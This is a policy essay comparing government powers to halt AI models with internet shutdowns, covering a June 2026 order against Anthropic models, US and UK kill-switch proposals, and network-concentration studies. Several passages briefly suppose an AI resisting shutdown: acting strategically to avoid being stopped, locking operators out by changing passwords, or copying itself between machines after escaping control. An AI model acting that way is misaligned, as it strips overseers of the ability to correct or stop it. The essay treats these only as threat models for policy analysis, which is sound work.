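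Even this arrangement can fail, either because nobody presses the button when they should or because someone presses it without cause. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button without cause can injure everyone riding, and a rule that makes this harder may also delay someone who needs to stop the escalator. A shutdown authority for AI has the same problem, made harder because outsiders can rarely see the hazard.

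The June order shows why Perez separates the evidence from the question of whose knowledge counts. Amazon, Anthropic and the government all had some technical knowledge of the jailbreak, and no published rule settled whose assessment should prevail. The same distinction fits network shutdowns such as Uganda's, where the security committee's judgement counted and the operators' did not. Perez draws his theory from examples of escalators, process plants and railways, so applying it to Uganda is an inference.

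Perez also studied what happens when AI systems do harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 incidents under a protocol that he fixed in advance. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. These results cannot show how failing to stop a harmful system compares with halting a harmless one, because a collection of incidents in which AI caused harm would contain few cases in which an official halted a harmless model. They therefore give less support to a stronger shutdown authority than they first seem to.

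Perez goes on to argue that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a network, might act strategically to avoid being stopped.

Rozenshtein reaches a similar position from the June order. He concludes that Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington wants to treat frontier models as national security assets it can switch on and off. He quotes an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published days before the Commerce letter. Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessors' findings showed that it posed unacceptable risks, but he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since the power would apply to his own company. But he asked for it before the government had used such a power against Anthropic, so his support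 is harder to dismiss as a reaction to the order.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left three things dangerously unclear: who can order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it is justified. These closely match three of Perez's four questions. They omit the fourth, whose knowledge counts, which was at the centre of the dispute over Fable 5.

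Legislators elsewhere have not answered these questions either. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system may run again. In the United States, an executive order issued a week before the Commerce letter recognised the risks of frontier models but did not specify who may halt one. Giella reports that the Senate blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in September. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump threatened before the election to veto legislation they led.

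One good reason to doubt that a law's design matters as much as these writers hope is that an official who finds a well-designed law too demanding may use a different one. The June order relied on an export law, and Cato asks Congress to restrict the whole range of executive powers that officials could use against AI.

The other reason is practical. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) argues that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. It finds that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know where the system was running, and on-site backup generators could keep it going. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through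 the courts. This offers some protection against abuse, because an official has no quick way around a company that won't cooperate, but it also makes the power less dependable in an emergency.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about facts, most importantly how far a typical order would reach. If officials halt one model and leave its competitors running, the harm from a mistaken or dishonest order stays limited. If they halt several companies at once, as ControlAI wants them to be able to do, the order begins to resemble an internet blackout, at least for people and businesses that depend on AI.

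People also disagree about how often a real emergency will arise and whether outsiders could recognise it. Officials would have more chances to disguise another motive if they used the power often or if independent experts couldn't examine the evidence. But supporters of the power resist making the evidence requirement too strict, because a government that had to wait for public proof might act too late.

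Which systems an order can reach depends on technology that is still changing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that publishing a model's weights does not let everyone use it at large scale, because that takes specialised chips most people cannot afford. Those chips usually sit in large data centres, where a government can intervene. If developers learn to train and run models across many scattered computers, governments could lose that point of control. They would then find it easy to halt only the companies with offices, customers and known data centres.

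The network record also comes chiefly from the governments of Myanmar and India, while the power now under debate would belong to the United States. People who think American courts, elections and newspapers restrain officials will give the record less weight than people who think officials anywhere use the tools they have. The June order is only one case, so it can't settle this disagreement, and people disagree about whether it was an abuse.

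Lawyers disagree about what should trigger a halt. A law that requires a specific event, such as a number of deaths, gives officials less discretion than one that requires a "credible risk", but it may also forbid a halt until people have died. Lawyers also disagree about whether a model's answers count as speech under the First Amendment. FIRE notes that judges already face this question in lawsuits against Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots. If the answers are protected speech, a company could challenge a halt on constitutional grounds, and the government would have more to justify. If they are not, FIRE expects that officials could dictate what chatbots tell people without having to threaten anyone.

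It also matters whether a judge can rule in time to make a difference, since a company gains little by winning its case after its customers have left. Finally, Congress would have to decide whether a new shutdown law replaces the use of export controls against models or adds to it. If both remain available, an official can choose whichever requires less proof.

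## A few AI companies against many network operators

The number of companies involved is the easiest to check of the supposed differences between networks and AI. If an official has to persuade dozens of operators to black out a country but only one company to halt a model, the power over AI looks easier to abuse. But this contrast holds only if control of networks is spread among as many operators as people tend to assume.

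### How many companies connect a country

The internet's early designers wanted a network that could survive heavy damage, so traffic can route around a broken link. But *Few Throats to Choke* (2018) describes how, over two decades of commercial operation, business incentives produced a hierarchy in which a very large share of all paths run through a few large networks. In some countries the hierarchy narrows to one or two gateways. Iran has many independently run networks, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka explain that they depend on the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company for their links abroad. The state can therefore cut them off almost simultaneously without any action by the networks themselves.

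In 2012 James Cowie, the chief technology officer of Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, ranked countries by how many of their domestic providers had a direct connection to a foreign provider. In his article, republished by Gizmodo as *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*, he suggested thinking of this number as roughly how many phone calls a government would have to make to disconnect the country. In *Internet Infrastructure*, Cowie (2013) checked the ranking against actual outages. He grouped more than 40 billion routing messages into 428,000 outages and found 17 countries that had lost at least 90 percent of their connections at some point since January 2012.

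| Providers with direct foreign links | Renesys's label | Countries in 2012 | Countries with a national outage, January 2012 to October 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Severe risk | 61 | 12 |
| 3–9 | Significant risk | 72 | 3 |
| 10–39 | Low risk | 58 | 2 |
| 40 or more | Resistant | about 32 | 0 |

About a fifth of the countries with one or two providers had a national outage, compared with 3 or 4 percent of those in the next two groups. This suggests that having only one or two providers makes a national outage more likely, but it is little evidence on whether ten are safer than five. The figures also include outages from every cause. Both of the low-risk countries that had outages lost service because of problems with undersea cables, and many of those in the severe group were small islands, where a single fault can have the same effect as a government shutdown order.

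*Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) combined outage measurements with Access Now's records to separate deliberate shutdowns from other failures. Between January 2018 and August 2021, it found 219 national shutdowns in 35 countries and 714 spontaneous outages in 150. Among countries with majority state-owned operators, shutdowns were more common where those operators held a larger share of the country's address space. Spontaneous outages showed no such pattern, so poor infrastructure is unlikely to explain the link. State ownership is common. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) identified 100 state-owned networks operating domestically in 41 countries.

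India does not fit the pattern. Renesys placed it in the low-risk group, yet Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists more than twice as many shutdowns there as in Iraq, which comes second. Almost all of India's shutdowns affect districts or other areas smaller than a state. These require compliance only from the operators serving the area, so they can be easy to impose even in a country where many companies have foreign connections. According to Bischof and colleagues, 72 percent of India's regional shutdowns affected only mobile networks.

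### Who owns the operators

A government may find it easier to give orders to a company it owns. In *Blocking the Bottleneck*, Freyburg and Garbe (2018) tested this on 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. They defined shutdowns to include throttling and blocks on major platforms, and found them in ten of the elections. For each election, they recorded whether the state was the majority owner of at least one internet provider, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether people other than government forces had committed election violence. They looked for combinations of these conditions that always went with a shutdown.

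All six elections in autocracies with a majority state-owned provider had a shutdown, whether or not there was violence. The other four shutdowns happened where the state had no majority stake in the provider but the election was violent. None of the 14 elections in democracies with a state-owned provider had a shutdown.

State ownership alone made no difference. Shutdowns accompanied 6 of the 20 elections in countries with a majority state-owned provider and 4 of the 13 elsewhere, about 30 percent in both groups. Ownership seemed to matter only among autocracies, where shutdowns accompanied all six elections with a state-owned provider and three of the five without one. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and some of the coding was uncertain. Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea restrict the internet so often that it was hard to tie a particular disruption to the election.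 Gabon counted as a democracy in the main analysis, although other indices rate it as an autocracy.

The Republic of Congo had only three licensed providers in 2016, all private, and they shut down when the interior minister asked them to. Uganda had eight. When its government ordered a block on social media that year, the major providers complied, but Vodafone Uganda, owned mainly by British and Dutch companies, stayed connected. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that private operators comply more readily if their owners are close to the ruling elite, come from authoritarian states or are expanding from emerging economies such as India and South Africa. In *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age*, Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg argue that investment from other autocracies lets a ruler expand internet access and still use the network for repression.

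Vodafone Uganda is a single case, but it shows how users can benefit from having more companies. With eight providers, there was a better chance that one would have different owners and different reasons to refuse.

### Egypt in January 2011

Egypt's internet blackout shows that a government may need only a few companies to cut off a country with many networks. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructed the blackout from public routing records. Fifty-one networks managed Egyptian internet addresses, but a few large ones dominated the connections abroad. Most of the undersea cables led to one building, the Ramses Exchange, which was the main connection point for the state-controlled telecommunications company. That company sold internet access and carried other providers' traffic.

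At 8 p.m. GMT on 27 January, 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses were visible to the rest of the world. Over the next two hours, 236 disappeared. The main cut began at 10:12 p.m., shortly after midnight in Cairo, and removed about 2,500 more within 20 minutes. By 11:30 p.m., 176 were left. The records do not show whether the operators received one order or several, and the researchers warn against inferring the sequence of decisions from the sequence in which the blocks disappeared.

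One operator, with 83 address blocks, stayed online at first. Observers speculated that the authorities had spared it because its customers included the stock exchange and several banks. On the evening of 31 January, all its blocks went offline at almost the same moment, and they stayed down until service returned across the country on 2 February.

Egypt was in Renesys's second group, with three to nine providers at the border. According to Gizmodo, the government needed several days to find and close the last connections. Having several providers did not prevent the blackout, but it kept some people connected for almost four more days. That much time can matter a great deal in a political crisis, and it gives the companies a chance to object and outsiders a chance to put pressure on the government.

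### How many orders would stop the leading US models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop the most capable models available to the public, so three orders would probably be enough to stop the leading US models. Cloud companies also sell access to some of these models, so a cautious government might send those companies orders too. Even covering every large US developer would take far fewer than 40 orders. By Cowie's measure, the US AI industry looks more like Egypt's internet in 2011 than the US internet.

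A single AI model is easier to shut down than the internet in most countries, because one company controls every official copy. In June 2026 a single letter led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide in less than five hours. The only comparable countries are those where a single company controls the international connections, as in Cuba in 2013. Cuba connected two new undersea cables that year, but Cowie points out that the same company controlled both, so they did not reduce the government's control. Similarly, running a model in data centres on several continents does not make it harder to shut down, since all the copies stop if the developer obeys an order.

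The resemblance is weaker in ownership and politics. The US government does not own a majority of any of these three companies. The country-years with national shutdowns in Bischof and colleagues' data had a median score of 0.15 on a 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy, and none scored above 0.48. In Freyburg and Garbe's sample, democracies with state-owned providers could have cut access during an election but did not. This gives people who trust American institutions some reason to be reassured.

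However, that comfort depends on the restraint of officials, not on the structure of the industry. Having 40 network providers gives a country some protection even if its government stops caring about the law, but three AI companies offer much less. The network research therefore supports only the limited conclusion that concentration makes an order easier to carry out, while the political system has more influence than concentration on whether anyone gives the order.

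There is little evidence about whether AI companies would refuse an unjustified order. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons in June but complied the same evening, and one company's response to one letter is weak evidence of what others would do. Responses to several orders, including ones that companies challenged or delayed, would show whether the companies' money and lawyers make up for their small number.

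### What the orders would not reach

If a government stopped all three companies, a good deal of AI would still be running. The largest gap in the halt would be open-weight models. The further these lag behind the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, the less they would weaken the halt.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the method. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The average gap in score is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so an open model can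 be only a few months behind and still be clearly less capable.

*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The gap is probably smaller on public benchmarks because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. If so, the private benchmarks give the better estimate. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities, which were the reason for the June order.

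By these figures, ordering a developer to halt a newly released model with a dangerous new ability can keep that ability from most people for four to ten months. After that, anyone who can pay for the hardware may have an open model that does the same thing. The delay may be worth having, since defenders can use it to fix the flaws that the model can find. But a halt that lasts for years would still restrict the company long after people could get the same ability from open models.

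Open models can already do serious damage to computer security. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. Even so, the attacks needed only one click from the victim. No order to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would have prevented them.

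Foreign developers are a separate limit, although this overlaps with the limit posed by open-weight models because Chinese companies make GLM and Kimi, two of the strongest open-weight families. A US agency can punish a company that has staff, assets or customers in the United States, but it has much less influence over one that does not. It could order American cloud companies to stop hosting a foreign model, which would inconvenience many users but not affect copies running in other countries.

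Stolen weights are the hardest case, because the thief has no reason to obey anyone and may keep the theft secret. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very challenging once malicious actors have its weights. Developers could in theory build models that run only on particular hardware, making stolen copies useless elsewhere, but the paper rates that technology's readiness as low. Better protection of the weights is closer to practical use but also needs significant work.

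### Stopping a company and stopping a market

A complete halt can mean that one company no longer provides a model to anyone, or that nobody can get the same ability from any source. The June order came close to the first but fell far short of the second, because customers could still use other companies' products and Anthropic's older models.

All the network operators in a country sell access to the same internet, so customers whose operator shuts down can regain full access by switching to one that is still connected. A government that wants a blackout therefore has to close nearly all of them, which is why Egypt's government pursued the last operator still connected. AI companies sell different models, so a single order is enough to make Fable 5 unavailable everywhere. Even orders to every US company, however, would not make AI unavailable.

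How much the AI industry's concentration helps an official therefore depends on the official's goal. Hurting a particular company takes one order, and competing products do not get in the way. Depriving the public of AI in general is a much harder task than the one Egypt's government faced. Removing a dangerous ability, if that is the real aim, falls somewhere in between and gets harder every month after the model's release. The power is most dependable for the purpose that most resembles abuse, which is a better reason for concern than the small number of companies alone.

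Market shares help to estimate how much a single order would disrupt, but they are a poor measure of how complete a halt would be, because they don't show how easily customers could find a substitute. Customers might be able to replace a market leader's product in an afternoon, while a company with a small share might be the only source of a particular ability. Replacement is becoming easier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. They add that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. Even if a model can do a task in a test, a business may not be able to switch to it within a week.

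The best evidence would come from what customers do after a halt. Usage records from June could show how many Fable 5 users moved to another closed model, how many moved to an open one and how many waited. To judge whether the halt improved safety, investigators would need to test whether the best open model also had the specific ability that worried officials. If it did, the danger remained even though the halt had removed a supplier.

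If a halt is incomplete, a government could turn to broader measures. *Technical Requirements* considers it relatively simple to shut down a dangerous system that runs only in data centres. If the system has spread across personal computers, the paper is unsure whether anyone could stop it. The last resorts it lists for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Cutting a region's electricity would also cut its internet access. These measures are meant for extreme emergencies, but they show how pursuing a complete halt can greatly expand a narrow power.

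### The switch as a target for attackers

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act worry about concentration for a different reason. If one instruction can stop a model that banks and power companies depend on, criminals and hostile states will want to send it. A CyberScoop article therefore compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access, and argues that Congress would be deliberately creating a point of failure and advertising it.

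The article also concedes that the analogy has limits. The access built into the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas misuse of a kill switch would take a service away. Losing a service is less harmful in some respects, because the owner notices at once and can restore it, while a stolen message can't be made secret again. But the loss could be worse if the service was helping to run a water system.

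The main reply is that the ability to stop a hosted model already exists. Anthropic withdrew two models in June, though no law required it to install a switch. Any company that serves a model from its own computers could do the same, as could an attacker who took over the right staff accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill would require developers to maintain this ability, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. The Clipper Chip gave the government its own means of access, which the government does not need to stop a hosted model as long as the company's staff carry out the order.

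This answers much of the objection but not all of it. A legal duty to stop quickly could lead companies to remove checks that slow down intruders, such as a requirement that two people approve the change. Staff who expect emergency government orders may also be easier to fool with a forged one. The department could reduce both problems by writing careful rules, for example by requiring the company to confirm every order through a separate channel.

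The reply fails if the company has lost control of its own system. The Washington Examiner article opens with a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its operators, which the article treats as science fiction. A switch that relied on those passwords would then be useless. A separate mechanism that worked even when the normal controls did not might help, but it would also give attackers a second way to stop the model. CyberScoop's criticism applies most strongly to such a design.

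Security testing could settle more of this dispute than historical analogies can. A company could hire specialists to try to trigger a false shutdown under its current controls, and then again under the controls a new law would require. If they succeeded more often or more quickly the second time, the critics would be right about that design. The tests should also include forged government orders, since an attacker may find it easier to deceive an employee than to break into a server.

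## Halting one model against blacking out a region

The harm from a shutdown order depends on how much it turns off and how few companies have to obey it. An order about AI could stop anything from one customer's account to every computer in a building. The argument that AI shutdowns are milder than internet shutdowns assumes an order between these extremes, one that halts a single model.

### From one account to a data centre

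The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would require AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end user access, shut the system down, and suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these. The department's rules on what companies must be able to do could include the milder measures but would not have to.

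| What stops | Place in the AI Kill Switch Act | Who loses service | Closest network measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account or pattern of use | One of the four required abilities | One customer, or everyone who uses the model in a certain way | Disconnecting one subscriber |
| One capability | For the Secretary to consider in the rules | People who need that function | Filtering one kind of traffic |
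| Normal speed (throttling) | For the Secretary to consider in the rules | All the model's users, in part | Throttling a network |
| One model | The other three required abilities | All the model's users | A platform block |
| One company's models | No separate measure | All the company's AI customers | Shutting down one operator |
| A data centre | Not mentioned | Everyone whose services run there | A regional blackout |

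An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so to stop a whole company, an official would have to argue that an incident involving one model justified halting the company's other models. But the bill lists the four actions as ones an order "may include", which could leave room for others.

Even the narrowest measure can affect many people, because a "use pattern" might be one hacker's habits or a request that thousands of programmers make every day. Suspending everyone who asked Fable 5 to fix code, the request at the centre of the June dispute, would have cut off many people doing ordinary work.

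Account suspension also has the loosest grounds. The company or the Secretary can identify an account as posing a risk of a serious incident, of breaking the law, or of breaching the company's terms of service, which may forbid quite minor conduct. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a serious incident had occurred, but the text does not require the suspended customer to have had any part in it.

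The bill also does not require the Secretary to try the mildest measure first, although a court might read such a duty into the word "proportionate". A narrow measure is only possible if the company has the tools to carry it out. In June, Anthropic could not exclude foreigners without also excluding other users, and it had to train a new classifier before it could block the disputed technique. Requiring companies to build such tools in advance could spare many users from losing access, which is a good argument for this part of the bill.

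### The British proposal to shut down data centres

Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposal would allow the widest shutdown in the table. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting essential computer systems, is titled *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, supported it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

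The amendment takes its definition of a data centre from the general cybersecurity rules. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) that this definition uses a centre's capacity as a sign of how essential it is. The definition does not depend on what the computers are doing. Sobel told MPs on 16 June that AI data centres are one of four types, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but the amendment is not limited to that type. It also doesn't expressly limit an order to the building where the emergency began, though its sponsors presumably intended that.

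This brings the proposal closer to a blackout. A large data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and a newspaper as well as an AI company. In the same speech Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Westminster Brief's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations* records that the government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, giving them the same status as energy and water supplies. Most of the UK's data centres are in Greater London. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told the House that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 percent of the British public cloud market. In a shutdown, customers without working copies elsewhere would lose service because of a problem in somebody else's software.

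The amendment defines a catastrophic risk partly as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services. Shutting down a big data centre could itself cause such disruption, yet the amendment doesn't require anyone to weigh the harm of a shutdown against the harm it would prevent. The disruption would still be less severe than a regional internet blackout, because most people could make phone calls and reach any service hosted elsewhere.

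The best argument for such a broad power is that officials may not know which program in a building is causing the damage. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the power a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. If such a system were copying itself between machines, an order to stop one named model might achieve nothing.

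The amendment was not among the three that MPs voted on in June, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) notes, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Clement-Jones and two other peers had tabled a stronger version by late August. This version covers any AI system deployed on a substantial scale. Companies that failed to prepare for an order, for example by not running emergency exercises, would commit a crime, and those responsible could be imprisoned for up to two years. Its definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system that infers how to produce predictions or decisions, which would probably include a bank's fraud detection software.

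Clement-Jones also tabled a much narrower clause. It would let the government's AI Security Institute require a company to suspend or restrict a frontier system that fails safety standards, if the system poses a material risk to essential services. The institute would have to consider whether its regulation was proportionate, evidence-based and transparent. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers' own October amendment would instead give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed "Power to stop" among the gaps in British AI rules.

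### What people lose

In a blackout, people lose the means to call for help. In January 2025, Myanmar's military cut phone lines and internet in Tamu township while its aircraft were bombing nearby towns. An aid worker quoted by Rosson and Anthonio said people there had come to treat a lost signal as a warning of an air strike and ran for shelter. Elsewhere in Myanmar, an activist described villagers sending someone by motorbike over dangerous roads to fetch help for a sick person. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the authorities shut down the internet during a rebel offensive against Goma, and a UN official said the loss of access severely hindered humanitarian work.

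People also lose access to news and contact with relatives. An Iranian living in Sweden went several days in June 2025 without knowing whether family members were alive. During Tanzania's five-day blackout that October, people filmed the authorities' violence but could at first get only small batches of the footage out of the country. Payments can fail even where a government tries to protect them. Uganda exempted banking networks from its 2026 shutdown, but a customer without a connection still cannot open a banking app.

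Access Now counted 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided in place and time with grave human rights abuses, but this does not show that one caused the other. In a war, it is hard to separate the harm of the blackout from the harm of the fighting. Access Now also campaigns against shutdowns, so it has reason to publish the worst accounts. However, the basic losses from shutdowns are not in doubt.

Halting one model leaves all of these services working. Someone whose chatbot stops can still call an ambulance, read the news, pay a bill and open a competing chatbot. The halt is milder even than blocking a messaging app such as WhatsApp, because people can change chatbots without needing their friends and relatives to switch too.

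### Where the difference shrinks

There is much less evidence about what people lose when an AI model stops. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 is an obvious case to study, but it probably did less harm than halting an established product would, because few businesses could have come to depend on the model in three days.

Failures of other computer systems give some idea of what losing an AI model could cost a company that depends on it. Onwurah told MPs that a cyberattack on the retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025 stopped its online sales for months, and that its half-year profit fell from £390 million to £3 million. Another MP said the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost it and its suppliers between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. Neither case involved the loss of an AI model, and both included damage that an orderly halt would not cause. Marks & Spencer's shoppers could easily buy clothes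 elsewhere, but the company could not easily replace its systems. Similarly, a halt that barely affects people who chat with a model could be very expensive for a company that has built its software around it.

The AI systems most exposed to a halt order are also the ones that the most people depend on. The American bill covers only companies with large revenues from AI. The peers' amendment covers systems available to a substantial number of people or to operators of essential services. Lawmakers have good reasons to focus on widely used systems, but this means an order would usually disrupt people who rely on the system.

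The American bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving operations to a backup or an earlier model. These considerations apply to the rules for companies but are not conditions of an emergency order. In Britain, Lord Ravensdale proposed that regulators deciding whether a supplier is critical should consider how many essential services rely on it and how easily they could replace it. The same two questions would be a sensible test before halting a model.

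A country without its own leading developers is also exposed to restrictions imposed abroad. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for defence against cyberattacks. Researchers had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by one estimate runs on 70 percent of websites. If Washington halted one American model, British users could switch to another. If it restricted several, they would be left with older, open-weight or Chinese models. According to ITPro, 74 percent of respondents to a survey by Proton worried about losing access to services. The survey did not measure how much they depended on those services, and Proton sells alternatives to American ones.

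A hospital group, a bank and a water company could produce better evidence by each turning off its main AI model for a day, with staff ready to restore it, and recording what stopped working and how long it took to replace the model. If most tasks resumed within an hour, halting a model would still be far less harmful than a blackout. If staff could no longer do the work by hand and another model gave unreliable results, the difference would be much smaller for those organisations.

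### More selective and more frequent

A narrower order does less harm each time, but a government with narrower tools is not necessarily less dangerous. Network shutdowns have become more selective in recent years, yet their number has grown. Rosson and Anthonio counted 58 platform blocks in 27 countries in 2023, 77 in 37 countries in 2024 and 94 in 40 countries in 2025. Over the same period, the yearly total of all shutdowns rose by 24.

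Platform blocks thus rose from about 20 percent of the total to 30 percent. If each block belongs to one counted shutdown, the number of shutdowns without a platform block fell slightly, from 231 to 227 to 219. Some governments may therefore have blocked apps instead of cutting connections, which would be an improvement. But there were 36 more shutdowns with blocks and only 12 fewer without them, so substitution cannot explain most of the increase. These figures are rough because a single shutdown can combine several methods, as Togo's did.

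Cuts to satellite internet rose faster, from 4 in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Although these cuts target a single technology, they often affect people indiscriminately. Chad's authorities cut off Starlink, the satellite service that was the only internet connection in two refugee camps, for three days by suddenly demanding permit fees. Tanzania's authorities added satellite service to an order that already covered the whole network, closing one of the last ways around it. Eight of the 14 cuts took place in Myanmar, where both the military and resistance forces restricted access. Rosson and Anthonio attribute the rise partly to the growing use of satellite internet. The rise is therefore weak evidence that governments are replacing broad shutdowns with narrow ones, and better evidence that they close new routes to the internet as people adopt them.

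Precise measures can also miss their target. Thai authorities twice cut internet, phone and electricity supplies across the border in Myanmar to stop online fraud operations. The fraudsters switched to Starlink and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a large markup. An AI order could fail similarly if a criminal group moved to an open-weight model while a company's ordinary customers lost a useful function.

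### Why a precise tool is tempting

A blackout hurts the government that orders it. Businesses lose sales, officials lose their own connections, and people who had no interest in politics become angry. When Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, it gave millions of people the same grievance on the same day. Protests grew so quickly that the government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. Corruption and the economy also drove the protests.

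Selective measures avoid much of this harm. Iran kept chosen users online during its blackouts, so it could cut off most of the population without cutting off everyone the state relied on. In June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 first for named organisations because they defended critical infrastructure, which is a plausible reason. But once a government can protect access for the customers it cares about most, it has less reason to restore everyone else's quickly.

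Suspending one customer's account would anger even fewer people than halting a model. Suppose an official wanted to hinder an opposition party that used an AI model to translate leaflets and analyse polling data. Halting the model would anger the company's other customers, including the official's own supporters, while suspending the party's account would affect only the party. The party could open an account with a competitor, so the damage might be small unless officials sent the same request to each of the leading companies.

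Small measures also tend to become routine. In 2025, Kenya blocked Telegram during national exams for the third year running, and Algeria and Jordan block messaging apps during exams every year. Venezuela was still blocking X and Signal in 2025, a year after the blocks began. Few governments could sustain a nationwide shutdown for that long.

Outsiders would find a suspended account much harder to notice than a blackout. Companies that monitor internet traffic cannot see whether one customer has access to one model. AI companies also suspend accounts for their own reasons, so a political suspension would look ordinary. The American bill offers some protection. A company would have to tell affected users about the order where practicable, and the Secretary would have to report each ordered action to Congress but would not have to publish the report.

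### Whether smaller harm outweighs more frequent use

Supporters of graduated measures can reply that internet shutdowns and account suspensions differ enormously in scale. If a government cuts off 10 million people for five days, they lose 50 million days of service in total. Officials would have to suspend about 137,000 people's accounts for a year to reach the same total. A day without the internet is also usually worse than a day without one AI model, so the true difference is larger.

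This arithmetic does not account for who is suspended. Suspending a few dozen journalists and organisers can do more political damage than their number suggests, because other people lose the benefit of their work and may become more cautious themselves. Even so, abolishing the narrow measures would be a mistake, because an official who could only halt an entire model would have to either ignore a dangerous customer or cut off hundreds of millions of harmless ones.

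A proportionality rule works best against wide orders. If one customer misuses a model, a judge can see that stopping it for everybody is excessive. The rule protects much less well against a badly chosen target, because suspending a single account will nearly always look small beside an incident that killed ten people or cost $100 million. Account suspensions also need a rule requiring that the customer was involved in the incident or is about to cause another. Congress could add one by removing the bill's reference to terms of service and requiring evidence about each account. The appeal process has a gap too, since the bill gives the company the right to challenge an order but includes no such right for the suspended customer.

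Better records could show whether narrow tools reduce harm overall. For networks, researchers could compare a country before and after it acquired equipment for blocking individual apps. If blackouts became rarer and shorter, and harm from the new blocks did not offset that improvement, supporters of narrow tools would be right. Researchers cannot answer this from global totals, because Myanmar and India account for half of them. For AI, the government could publish every order with its type, its length, the number of people affected and, for suspended accounts, the evidence connecting them to the incident. A few years of these records would show whether officials suspended accounts instead of ordering wider halts, or in cases where they would otherwise have done nothing.

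## Safety triggers against the suppression of dissent

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after finding that a serious AI incident had happened. Governments usually call their internet shutdowns safety measures too, when they explain them at all, even though they have mostly cut networks during wars and protests. A safety trigger protects people from abuse only if someone outside the government can tell when officials have invoked it falsely.

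### The reasons governments give for cutting networks

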